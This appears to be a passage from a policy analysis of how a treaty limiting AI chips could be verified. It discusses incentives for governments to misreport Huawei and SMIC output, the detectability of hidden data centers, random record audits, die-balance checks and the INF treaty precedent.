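Huawei's production figures now matter mainly to customers, investors and the officials who set export controls. An agreement limiting chips would give both governments stronger reasons to misstate their totals. If it froze totals at the declared level, a country could overstate its count to leave itself room to build more. Under a 90 percent cut, a country would gain by understating, because it would keep only a tenth of the chips it declared but all of those it hid.

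Hiding chips may be more tempting than hiding warheads was under nuclear arms control. A surplus warhead has little civilian use, but an owner can earn money from even an old accelerator. Private owners might therefore hide chips from their own government, even if that government intended to comply.

Evidence would probably also become scarcer. Outside estimates depend on company filings, trade data and people willing to talk to reporters, and a government with something to hide could restrict all three. Useful data can disappear quickly, as it did when SMIC stopped publishing its revenue by manufacturing process, whatever its reason. But an agreement could protect and reward whistleblowers, who have little reason to come forward now.

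Searching for data centers would find some hidden chips, but concealment makes this harder as well. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A single site at the upper end of that range would hold the equivalent of about 11 percent of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, many small sites could be as useful as one large one.

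Even two honest governments might not believe each other. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. A loose upper bound on chip production could make this suspicion worse by leaving room for a large number of hidden chips.

### How records and inspections could narrow the range

The best answer to these doubts is that many of the relevant records already exist. Anyone falsifying Huawei's past output would have to change its sales records and make them agree with SMIC's wafer counts, the memory makers' shipments, the packaging companies' test results and the customers' purchases. Each company kept its records for its own purposes, before anyone had a reason to prepare them for inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, including Huawei. They expect that even secret government projects bought most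 of their chips through traceable channels. Records made after negotiations begin would be less trustworthy, so preserving the existing ones early would help.

Inspectors would not need to check every record. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, then:

Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the records are false, checking 59 random records gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. The check works only if inspectors choose the records themselves and can compare each one with something physical, such as a chip with a matching serial number. It cannot reveal chips that were never recorded.

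To look for those, inspectors could check that the dies balance:

Opening stock + dies made = dies packaged + dies scrapped + closing stock

Because SMIC's yields are low, understating them by a few points could hide a significant share of its good dies among those reported as scrapped. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and SMIC declares a 20 percent yield when the true yield is 25 percent, it reports 16 good dies and hides 4, a quarter of the number declared. Inspectors would therefore want logs from the machines that test each die, as well as lithography logs that record how many wafers were processed. Falsifying one set of logs would be easier than keeping all of them consistent for years.

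Forecasts of China's 2026 HBM supply differ by a factor of 3.5, and audited figures would narrow that range considerably. If inspectors could establish the number of memory wafers and the die, stacking and packaging yields to within 5 percent each, the chip count would be accurate to about 10 percent, assuming independent errors. Under the same assumption, reaching 5 percent overall would require knowing each figure to within about 2.5 percent. If all four 5 percent errors were in the same direction, the count could be about 22 percent too high or 19 percent too low.

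Counting finished accelerators as they leave final testing would avoid multiplying these errors and include chips without HBM. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Accelerators are much smaller than missiles, and their function is not obvious from the outside, so inspectors would need access to the production lines.

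China might refuse access to its yield data and machine logs even if its declaration were honest. Washington would learn from them how well its export controls were working and which Chinese factories depended most on foreign equipment.
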